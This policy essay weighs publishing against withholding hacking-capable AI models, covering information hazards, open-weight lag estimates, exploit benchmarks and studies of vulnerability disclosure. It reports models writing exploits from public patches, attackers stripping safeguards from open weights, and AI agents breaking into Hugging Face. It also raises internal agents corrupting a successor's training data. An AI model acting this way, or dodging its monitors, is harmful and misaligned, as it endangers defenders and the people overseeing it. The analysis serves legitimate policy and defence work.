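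How much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing it from one another, and on whether they can use it. Some publications contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without money and further expertise. Publication therefore most helps people who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers publish. A new scientific insight mainly helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves, code helps less skilled people, and trained weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

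Defenders benefit if they learn something new from the publication, either a useful idea or the fact that they are in danger. A warning is redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology and everybody already knows it. Even a useful warning achieves little unless it leads more people to work on a solution, a good solution exists, and those who need it can afford to adopt it.

Software does well on these tests. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key and a few experiments, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. Locksmiths, who would have had to change locks by hand all over the world, called him irresponsible. The balance is worse still for nuclear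 weapons, because the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country that wants a bomb but doesn't help anyone build better shelters.

Shevlane and Dafoe place much of AI closer to the locks than to software, because AI often exploits social habits. Criminals once used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising one another by voice. That habit is useful, and no update can remove it. Software that detects synthetic voices might help, but somebody would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms. Attackers can also train their systems to evade detectors. The defenders best able to use published research, such as large social media companies, employ their own AI researchers and would probably have made the same discoveries without it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication does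 more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often in AI than in computer security.

They wrote this in 2020, six years before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison with software is better now, at least for hacking, because programmers can patch the software that an AI model attacks. It remains poor for voice cloning and biology.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common defence of publication that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is good advice for setting a norm, since otherwise every developer can use the others as an excuse to publish, but it is a poor guide to what one developer will achieve by staying silent if the others don't follow the norm.

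### When any one actor can publish

In a 2011 paper that Shevlane and Dafoe cite, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises when true information spreads and either causes harm or enables somebody to cause it. He distinguishes several kinds. The genetic sequence of a deadly virus is a data hazard, because the details themselves are dangerous. An idea hazard can arise without the details, because knowing that an approach works may be enough to lead others to pursue it. An attention hazard arises when somebody draws attention to already available facts that few people had thought important. A developer that announces a capability but withholds the model avoids much of the data hazard but can still create the other two.

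People who agree that information can be hazardous may still disagree about a particular case, and any one of them may be able to publish it. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that this biases the outcome towards publication even if everyone means well. Each person estimates the value of publishing with some error, so harmful information is published if the most optimistic person overestimates its value by enough.

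Suppose that N people judge independently and each has a probability p of wrongly thinking publication safe. The chance that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If ten people each wrongly decide to publish with probability p = 10%, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The chance that at least one publishes is about 65%. It is 41% with five people and 88% with twenty, even though no one in the group is reckless.

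The result assumes that developers judge independently. If ten developers rely on the same tests and consult the same experts, they will tend to be wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance stays at 10%. But competition can raise p, because a company that profits from release may judge it safe too readily.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They could pool their evidence, though when the evidence is itself hazardous, sharing it may be the step in dispute. Each could assume that they are the most optimistic member of the group, and so require stronger reasons before acting. Or they could leave the decision to an institution or a single person. Even letting the tallest member decide would remove the bias, because that person is no more likely than anyone else to be too optimistic.

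Requiring unanimous consent to publish replaces a bias towards publication with a bias against it, by the same arithmetic. Suppose publication would be useful, ten parties must consent, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. The chance that at least one blocks it is again about 65%. A warning about a flaw shared by ten companies' products could stall this way if each company had a veto. A majority vote, or one accountable body that hears all sides, avoids both biases.

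*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, notes that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede in the journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), that history doesn't clearly show that conformity would have produced better results. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right. A group can also share a bias towards secrecy, which the paper's model leaves out because it assumes that errors are equally likely in either direction. The curse still matters most for choices that nobody can undo, such as publishing an AI model's weights.

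### Do restrictions disarm defenders?

Security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that withholding hacking-capable models makes people less safe. He says defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Attackers can already use open-weight models only a few months behind the best, strip out the safeguards and train them further for hacking. They have little reason to rely on a company's hosted model, where dedicated teams would watch and block them. Restrictions on hosted models therefore mostly affect defenders, he concludes.

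This is a good argument for hosted release with monitoring, but it is weakest where it relies on the number of defenders. A million administrators don't combine their strength, since each protects a different system, and a single attacker with a good model can try all of those systems in turn. Saxe himself says that what matters is who adopts AI, how, and how fast, and he wants defenders to focus on neglected basics such as outdated software and missing two-factor authentication.

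Saxe also observes that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. This doesn't show that AI adds little to the danger, because the attackers who gain most from a new tool are those in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone, who couldn't break in before. Saxe adds that AI tools for deceiving people had been available for years without a catastrophe, and that AI had so far mostly improved existing methods of attack. He wrote this on 1 July 2026, so his account doesn't cover later attacks. During the period he describes, Anthropic kept its strongest hacking model for selected defenders, so his account is weak evidence about what wider release would have done.

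Saxe goes further and wants American companies to release stronger open-weight models. He warns that otherwise most AI in democratic countries could end up running on Chinese models, which would then execute commands on those countries' servers. He accepts that open weights would help attackers but considers dependence on China much worse. He doesn't quantify either risk, and different people would bear them. A government can accept more hacking in exchange for less dependence, but a hospital that criminals break into as a result had no part in that decision and may never use the model.

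*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by Thinking Machines, a company that publishes open-weight models, makes a more cautious case for openness. It acknowledges that release is irreversible, that wider access increases misuse, and that attackers could use released models against large numbers of unpatched systems. It therefore proposes starting with monitored access and vetted defenders, then moving towards open weights in stages as the evidence supports each one. It adds that the stages must move fast enough that what defenders learn is still relevant.

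The company published the weights of its own model, Inkling, after concluding that it was unlikely to add material risk beyond existing open models. It calls such a finding important but not sufficient. If every developer compared its model only with what others had already published, small increases in danger could add up to a large one without any single release failing the test.

### Are withheld models safe to use internally?

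Saxe is concerned with defenders outside the AI companies, but another argument for release is about what the companies do with models they keep to themselves. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, builds on Amodei's proposal for a waiting period before a company may use a new model to develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the model to be in public use for at least 90 days first. He still wants companies to do safety work, and the public version could refuse dangerous requests, including requests for advanced AI research.

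Patel argues that building a successor is the riskiest use of any model. If a company's monitors can't catch a user making a biological weapon, they can't be trusted to catch AI agents inside its data centre corrupting the next model's training data. He therefore objects to keeping such a model for internal research, because that prevents the less risky public uses while allowing the riskiest one.

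*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) gives the argument some support. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that many employees no longer believe the newest models can be released safely. Some of the debates were about keeping future models for internal use only. Mills also attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson agreed with part of Patel's premise, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

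But Patel's conclusion follows from only one of the two reasons a model can be unfit for the public. A model that deceives its users or escapes its restrictions is at least as dangerous in the laboratory. The danger of a model that does exactly what people ask depends on who is asking. A company can't release an obedient model that would help any terrorist design a virus, but it might reasonably let its own vetted researchers use the model for programming. Patel's comparison of monitors only partly answers this objection, since a filter that misses a disguised question about viruses may be a different tool from the one that monitors the model's own conduct.

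His rule would change incentives much as a patch deadline does. A company that couldn't build a successor until its safeguards were good enough for the public would have a strong reason to improve them, but also a reason to decide that they were already good enough, because each week of further testing would delay its research. Somebody outside the company would therefore need to set the standard. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, finds the proposal convincing overall but doubts that a trouble-free public period would show that a model is safe to use for building its successor, because ordinary users wouldn't give it the tasks or access that this work would involve.

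In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton argues that companies should use only publicly released models for their own research, partly so that outsiders can see how far AI has progressed. Using data from METR's assessment, Brinton calculates that Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones by an average of about 5 points on a capability index between late February and late September 2026.

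Patel expects the gap to grow. Release requires safeguards, legal work and training for tasks that the company's own researchers don't need, and each new model that replaces workers may provoke the public or the government. Income from users also matters less to a company that expects to gain far more from reaching superintelligence first. Patel cites a leaked letter from the investment firm Situational Awareness, which says that Anthropic itself accounts for roughly a third of all use of its Claude models, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year. The figure doesn't measure how much stronger the internal models are.

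The public can still learn what a model can do when a company withholds it. People learned that an unreleased version of Claude could prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had gone unproven for more than 150 years, because an Anthropic mathematician presented the proof. But companies choose which results to present, and Patel's rule would only partly correct this. If the public version refused to do advanced AI research, its users couldn't observe the ability that worries him most. Independent evaluators with full access and the right to publish could tell the public more, without giving criminals the model for 90 days.

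The AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2026) starts from the same imbalance but says that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should block its own staff from using that model. He opposes a slowdown himself and wants AI opened up. Such a ban would test the company's sincerity at no risk to the public, but it wouldn't teach the public anything about the model.

Patel and Brinton's proposals don't require open weights, so the objection that release is irreversible applies to them less than to Saxe's. A developer can withdraw a model whose weights it hasn't released, as Anthropic did for a time with Fable in 2026. But withdrawing a model doesn't help people its users have already harmed.

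## Measurements of how fast AI capabilities spread

To estimate how much time withholding a model can gain, researchers measure how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed models, which run on their developers' servers. They give both kinds of model the same test, find the first closed model that scored at least as well as a given open one, and count the days between the two release dates.

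*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) examined Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on a general index. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, though neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, and then it drops.

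This calculation gives the age of the closed models that today's best open model can match, whereas defenders want to know how long today's best closed model will stay unmatched. As the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* explains, nobody can measure that until an open model catches up. If closed models have just made an unusually large jump, past lags may be a poor guide to how long open models will take to repeat it.

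### What the figures leave out

Most measurements of the lag between closed and open models start at the closed model's public release, but its developer may have had it for months by then. Raschka mentions this possibility, and the research group Epoch AI warns that its estimates may be too low because leading companies don't always release their most capable models. This omission matters here because the dispute is about withheld models. If a company keeps a model private for three months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months after the release, the true lag is seven months.

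Developers can also train for particular tests. The LessWrong post used 17 tests, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. Open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones, which suggests that some of their developers had trained on the public questions or tuned their models to them. Part of the difference may also arise because testers who want to keep their questions private often run Chinese models through other hosting companies, whose copies sometimes perform slightly worse.

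Results also depend on how large a budget testers give a model. The firm Lyptus Research measured hacking ability by the length of the tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a human expert would need. The summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex reached 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). When the testers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the figure rose to 10.5 hours, and a well-funded attacker could use a larger budget still.

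### The British study of hacking skill

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured the lag in hacking specifically. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI tested both on 70 narrow tasks in areas such as exploiting flaws, attacking websites and cryptography. It rated 18 of the tasks as suitable for a technical person with little security experience, 25 for someone with one to three years in the field, 19 for three to ten years, and 8 for experts with more than ten. The models had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

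GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated network by themselves. One of the networks, The Last Ones, imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was new.

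From these results AISI concluded that open models trail by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. The new range describes GLM-5.2, since V4-Pro was further behind on the simulated network. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. The networks also lack active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded company. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

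The open models were much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro also achieved less on the network, so a fairer comparison uses tasks that both models in each pair solved every time. On those tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro $0.28. Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers tried again.

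### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI combines many tests into a general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind closed models on this index. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed model is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model had to score strictly higher, the lag would be six months.

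Epoch later made a separate index for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) reported that Z.ai's next release, GLM-5.3, was the best open model on that index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for open models, estimates a lag of 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks each model can complete.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open model |
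|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, averaged over five months | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on a simulated network | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task completed | 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability on a single day | 3 months |

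Much of the difference between these estimates comes from what the tests measure. Open models seem to do worst when they must plan and carry out a long attack, though AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task. Raschka's figure is low partly because it measures general ability and partly because a strong open model had come out a month earlier. The lag also varies by country of origin. On the same day, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

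The estimates disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed, while Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The LessWrong post finds that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. Trend lines have been little help in predicting the next model. Dborin, in *Prediction*, forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka found a lag of 93 days on that date.

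Nor does a lag in months show how much weaker the open model is. If the length of task that the best models can handle doubles every d months, a model that is L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/d).

At Mozilla's lag of 4.4 months, closed models, which double in capability every 5.5 months, are ahead by a factor of about 1.74. Hacking ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus found that Z.ai's earlier model GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so they could handle hacking tasks about twice as long as GLM-5 could. If progress sped up, the same lag would mean a larger difference in capability.

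### Falling costs

How many people can use an AI capability depends on its price as well as on whether they can download it. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3-mini. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

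Prices fall fastest soon after a capability appears, which is when defenders are supposed to be preparing. The rate of decline is about 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

The 13-fold figure is only a rough guide. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of price declines of 3.23-fold a year on one mathematics test and 24.5-fold on another, and of up to 1,000-fold for token prices at some levels of performance. None of these figures measures the price of a successful cyberattack. They track the price of using models, which is a poor guide to what a rival would pay to train one. The cheapest model may also be a closed one, like Luna, whose developer can still monitor and ban its users.

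Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's research, includes a more useful finding for models outside anyone's control. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. That lag is shorter than the couple of years in Toner's argument against permanent nonproliferation.

### Have open models matched Claude Mythos Preview?

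GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was clearly weaker than Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both models for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On ExploitBench, a model receives 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and earns points for each stage it completes toward a full exploit. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the points and GLM-5.2 earned 21.4%. On a set of difficult hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved 65.6% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%. Overall, CAISI rated GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to Opus 4.6's, which agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks.

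That June, Z.ai's chief executive predicted a "Mythos-class" model before the first quarter of 2027, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns*. In August the company announced GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws in source code, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Both of those models are newer than Mythos Preview.

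This is decent evidence that an open model can find flaws about as well as the best closed ones, though Z.ai ran the test itself after training the model for this kind of work. The scores are so close that CyberGym may no longer distinguish between strong models.

Building exploits is harder. On ExploitBench, Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 54.4% and Mythos 5 at 78.0%. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57.2%, close to GLM-5.3's result, which is the best argument that open models have nearly caught up with Mythos Preview. But the two scores come from different testers, and Z.ai's method may produce slightly higher scores, since it gave GLM-5.2 24.4% on the same test, three percentage points more than CAISI did.

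A partial score also doesn't show how many attacks would work. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a joint American and British test of Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K3. Z.ai's own tests gave Kimi K3 32.2% on ExploitBench. In the joint test, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it 20 times on average.

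Epoch's hacking index places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview. Counting from Epoch's publication in October gives March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Together, the results suggest that GLM-5.3 rivals newer closed models at finding flaws and comes close to Mythos Preview at exploiting them, but they don't establish a full match. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after all these comparisons and may have narrowed the gap further. Attackers don't need a full match, though. Epoch found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

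Defenders have more reason to worry about how Z.ai made the model than about its exact rank. According to its Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3* has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training, during which hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights in June. Toner had warned that a new technique could make already released models much better at hacking and leave almost no buffer. Z.ai more than doubled its exploit score in two months, though another group would have needed similar training tasks and computing power to do the same.

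### Z.ai delays its own weights

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws and said its models had already found more than 2,400. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said they knew of no Chinese lab that had previously publicly cited safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights.

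The two-week delay affected only downloads, since subscribers could use the model on Z.ai's servers from the start, according to the DeepLearning.AI article. It was also much shorter than the 90 days that Anthropic's researchers allow for fixing a single flaw. The partners could find and report some flaws in two weeks, but few software makers could have fixed them and delivered the fixes to users.

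Z.ai's safeguards included filters for risky requests, monitoring of the model's work and training to refuse malicious tasks. But Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people used or modified the model after release. Its delay therefore only gives chosen defenders a brief head start. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models, and the companies can keep that restriction for as long as they want.

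### How much of the lag defenders can use

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders "with access to the most capable closed systems". Most defenders don't have that access, so the lag is at most how long they can use better AI before attackers have it too. Some get no head start. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the safeguards on American models blocked its requests, so it used GLM-5.2, which any attacker could also download. An organisation that refuses to run Chinese models may even be behind the attackers. On Raschka's figures for December, its open model would have been about three months behind the one available to criminals.

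Defenders without access can still install security fixes from better-equipped companies and do work that needs no AI, such as replacing outdated machines, but both take time. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, points out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Suppose open-weight models lag closed ones by six months, and the hospital's software supplier gets access to the closed model after two months and needs three more to find and fix the flaws. The hospital then has one month to install the fixes.

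## Statistical studies of software vulnerability disclosure

How long that hospital has to install the fixes also depends on when researchers publish the flaws they found. Security specialists have changed their rules on this several times since the 1980s, and economists have measured some of the effects.

### From secrecy to deadlines

In the 1980s, people who found a flaw usually told the software's maker and kept quiet. Many makers then did nothing, since hardly anyone outside the company knew about the flaw. Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing a flaw at once, whether or not a patch exists. From 1993 they could do this on the public mailing list Bugtraq, where some also posted exploit code. Many customers approved. Datamation reported a survey of more than 300 users in which 39% wanted to hear about flaws immediately and another 29% within a week. Makers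 usually took about a month to tell users, if they told them at all.

CERT/CC, the American coordination centre, settled on a compromise in 2000. It would tell the software's maker about a flaw first, then publish it after 45 days, whether or not it had been patched. It thought 45 days was already hard for a large company to meet and that a shorter deadline wouldn't produce patches any sooner. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, chose 90 days when it started in 2014. This gave makers a realistic amount of time to fix a flaw but stopped them from leaving it open indefinitely.

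Project Zero later focused on whether users were installing the patches. In 2020 it began withholding details for the full 90 days even if the maker fixed the flaw sooner. From 2021 it gave makers up to 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 days to install the patch (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*).

In 2025 Project Zero also started announcing each report about a week after sending it to the company. The notice names the company, the product and the deadline, but withholds all technical details, including those needed to exploit the flaw. Project Zero wanted to reach companies that build on other companies' software. If a chip maker fixes its driver, for example, phone makers still have to add the fix to their own updates, and an early notice lets them ask for it.

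### Does publicity speed up repair?

If makers patch too late because users bear most of the losses, as the formal models assume, they should patch sooner once a flaw is public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a maker that hadn't yet released a patch nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on a given day.

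If software makers patched 2% of the remaining flaws each day while the flaws were secret, half the flaws would have a patch after about 34 days, compared with about 14 days if the flaws were public. An earlier version of the research, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days.

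The earlier version also found that software makers responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. It suggests that CERT/CC may have had better contacts with makers and given them useful analysis. If so, a trusted organisation can speed up repairs partly by explaining the flaw well, which it can do in private.

The main weakness of this evidence is that the published flaws were not chosen at random. Finders may publish a flaw because the vendor has ignored them, and they may keep the most dangerous flaws private, which vendors tend to patch first anyway. Both would make publicity look less effective than it is. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, reanalysed the researchers' data for 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched for longer than private ones.

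After adjusting for severity and other differences, the blogger concluded that patches took about 35% longer when disclosure was private, and 63% longer in a revised version. But the first model's published output appears to show the opposite. In this type of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the average effect of private disclosure is positive. The coefficients for severe flaws and open-source makers are also positive, which matches the original researchers' finding that both get faster patches. The effect of private disclosure also reverses direction in 2003, and the model explains little of the variation. The reanalysis therefore doesn't confirm the original result, and the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how researchers adjust for differences between the flaws.

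Project Zero's record is evidence about disclosure deadlines, not immediate publication. Between February 2015 and July 2019, by its own count, 1,434 of its reports led to a fix or reached the deadline. Makers fixed 1,224 of the flaws within 90 days and another 174 during a 14-day grace period, and the team published the other 36 without a patch. Makers therefore fixed 83% of the 210 flaws still open on day 90 in the next two weeks. That suggests they were working to the deadline, though some of those patches would have come out then anyway, because many companies release updates once a month.

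In 2021, software makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws Project Zero reported, compared with about 80 days in 2018. These figures lack a comparison group of similar flaws reported without a disclosure deadline, so other improvements in the industry may explain part of the change. Project Zero also deals mostly with large companies that employ security teams, such as Apple and Microsoft. Its results are weak evidence of how volunteers or a small company that makes hospital equipment would respond.

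### Does publication bring more attacks?

Faster repair may not help users if publication also attracts attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, measured attacks using 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to record intruders. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit them during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. Some flaws changed status during the study, so the researchers could compare them with flaws that hadn't.

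| Change in a flaw's status | Change in attacks per computer per day | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Secret flaw becomes public without a patch | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| Maker patches a flaw that was already public | −0.48 | 0.24 |
| Maker patches a secret flaw, which makes it public | +0.25 | 0.20 |

By these figures, the worst option is to publish without a patch. The last result is too imprecise to rule out no effect. The researchers also ran regressions, which gave rather different answers. In one, publication added only 0.11 attacks a day, and a patch for a public flaw increased attacks by 0.17 a day. Another, which accounted for the age of each flaw and patch, implied that a patch prevented about 31 attacks a day, although the flaws in the data attracted fewer than one a day on average. In all three analyses, publication without a patch is associated with more attacks than secrecy, but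 the estimated effect of a patch differs widely.

Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few unusual flaws could have strongly influenced the results. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation, and they count attempts rather than losses. If attacks double after publication but most users have installed a patch, the damage may still fall.

The honeypots also recorded attacks on flaws that nobody had yet published. These accounted for 37 of the 153 cases in which Arora and colleagues saw a flaw under attack during one of the nine periods. Attackers may therefore know about a flaw even when it is kept from the public. When makers published a flaw together with its patch, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for flaws published without a patch. The researchers suspect that patches helped attackers, who could study the correction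 to find the flaw.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, used a much larger dataset of 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. It compared flaws that finders had published immediately with flaws they had first reported privately. Attacks on the immediately published flaws began sooner and reached more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because they also ended sooner. An earlier version, Ransbotham and Mitra's *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (2013), had found that immediate disclosure slightly reduced the total.

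In a summary for the LSE Business Review, the two researchers caution against concluding that private reporting is better. They argue that attackers drop a flaw when it stops working, so an earlier end to the attacks suggests that defenders protected themselves sooner. This is plausible, but the alerts don't show how many attacks succeeded. A hundred attacks in the first week probably do more damage than a hundred spread over three months, since fewer computers have been patched by then.

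As in the study of patches, the finders chose how to disclose each flaw and may have published different kinds of flaws from those they reported privately. Detection could also bias the results, because security companies can write a rule to recognise an attack as soon as a flaw is public, while some attacks on secret flaws may have gone unrecorded. The firms also paid for security monitoring, which many hospitals and schools can't afford.

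Mitra and Ransbotham found that full disclosure accelerated attacks most when researchers were reporting many flaws at once. They suggest attackers may target these periods because defenders are busy. This finding matters more now that AI models can find flaws faster than people can repair them.

There is less evidence about publishing the exploit code itself. The honeypot study included the availability of exploit code or instructions as a factor, but its estimate was too imprecise to show an effect in either direction. In a more recent case, Dark Reading's *Botnets Send Exploits Within Days to Weeks After Published PoC* describes honeypots that detected attacks on a Fortinet network product within six days of the exploit code's release. The timing suggests that the code helped the attackers, but without a comparison with similar flaws whose exploits stayed private, nobody can tell how long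 they would have needed to write their own.

### The patch gap

All these studies predate AI models that can write exploits. At the time, a patch gave attackers a clue, but using it took skill and patience. An attacker had to compare the software before and after the patch, work out which flaw it fixed, and find a way to exploit that flaw on unpatched computers. The WannaCry attack in 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch.

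The patch gap has two parts. The first occurs in open-source software, where anyone can often see a correction in the public code before the maker includes it in an update. Users can only wait during this time. The second part lasts from the update's release until the user installs it. Many companies take six months or more to install updates for severe flaws in their web servers.

AI makes delays in releasing and installing patches more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* that Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox patches, the first in just under an hour. Those 18 patches were visible in Mozilla's public code for a median of 19 days before release. Mythos Preview also built exploits for eight flaws in the core of Windows, for about $2,000 each on average. Windows Autopatch, which Xiao and colleagues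 consider one of the faster ways to manage updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11.

The Firefox exploits worked against the part of the browser that runs JavaScript, which was tested separately from the rest of the browser. A real attacker would also need to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Still, Xiao and colleagues think writing exploits used to be the main obstacle for attackers, because few people could do it.

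When Xiao and colleagues published these results in June 2026, Anthropic was still restricting access to Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI reported that it had used the open-weight GLM-5.3 to produce Firefox exploits that needed only one click from the victim. The exploits covered six releases and used fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The two tests aren't directly comparable, but GLM-5.3 appeared four months after Mythos Preview, so withholding the earlier model gave software makers only a few months to ship fixes faster before an open model could exploit the delay. Mozilla used some of that time to start releasing small updates about once a week instead of once a month.

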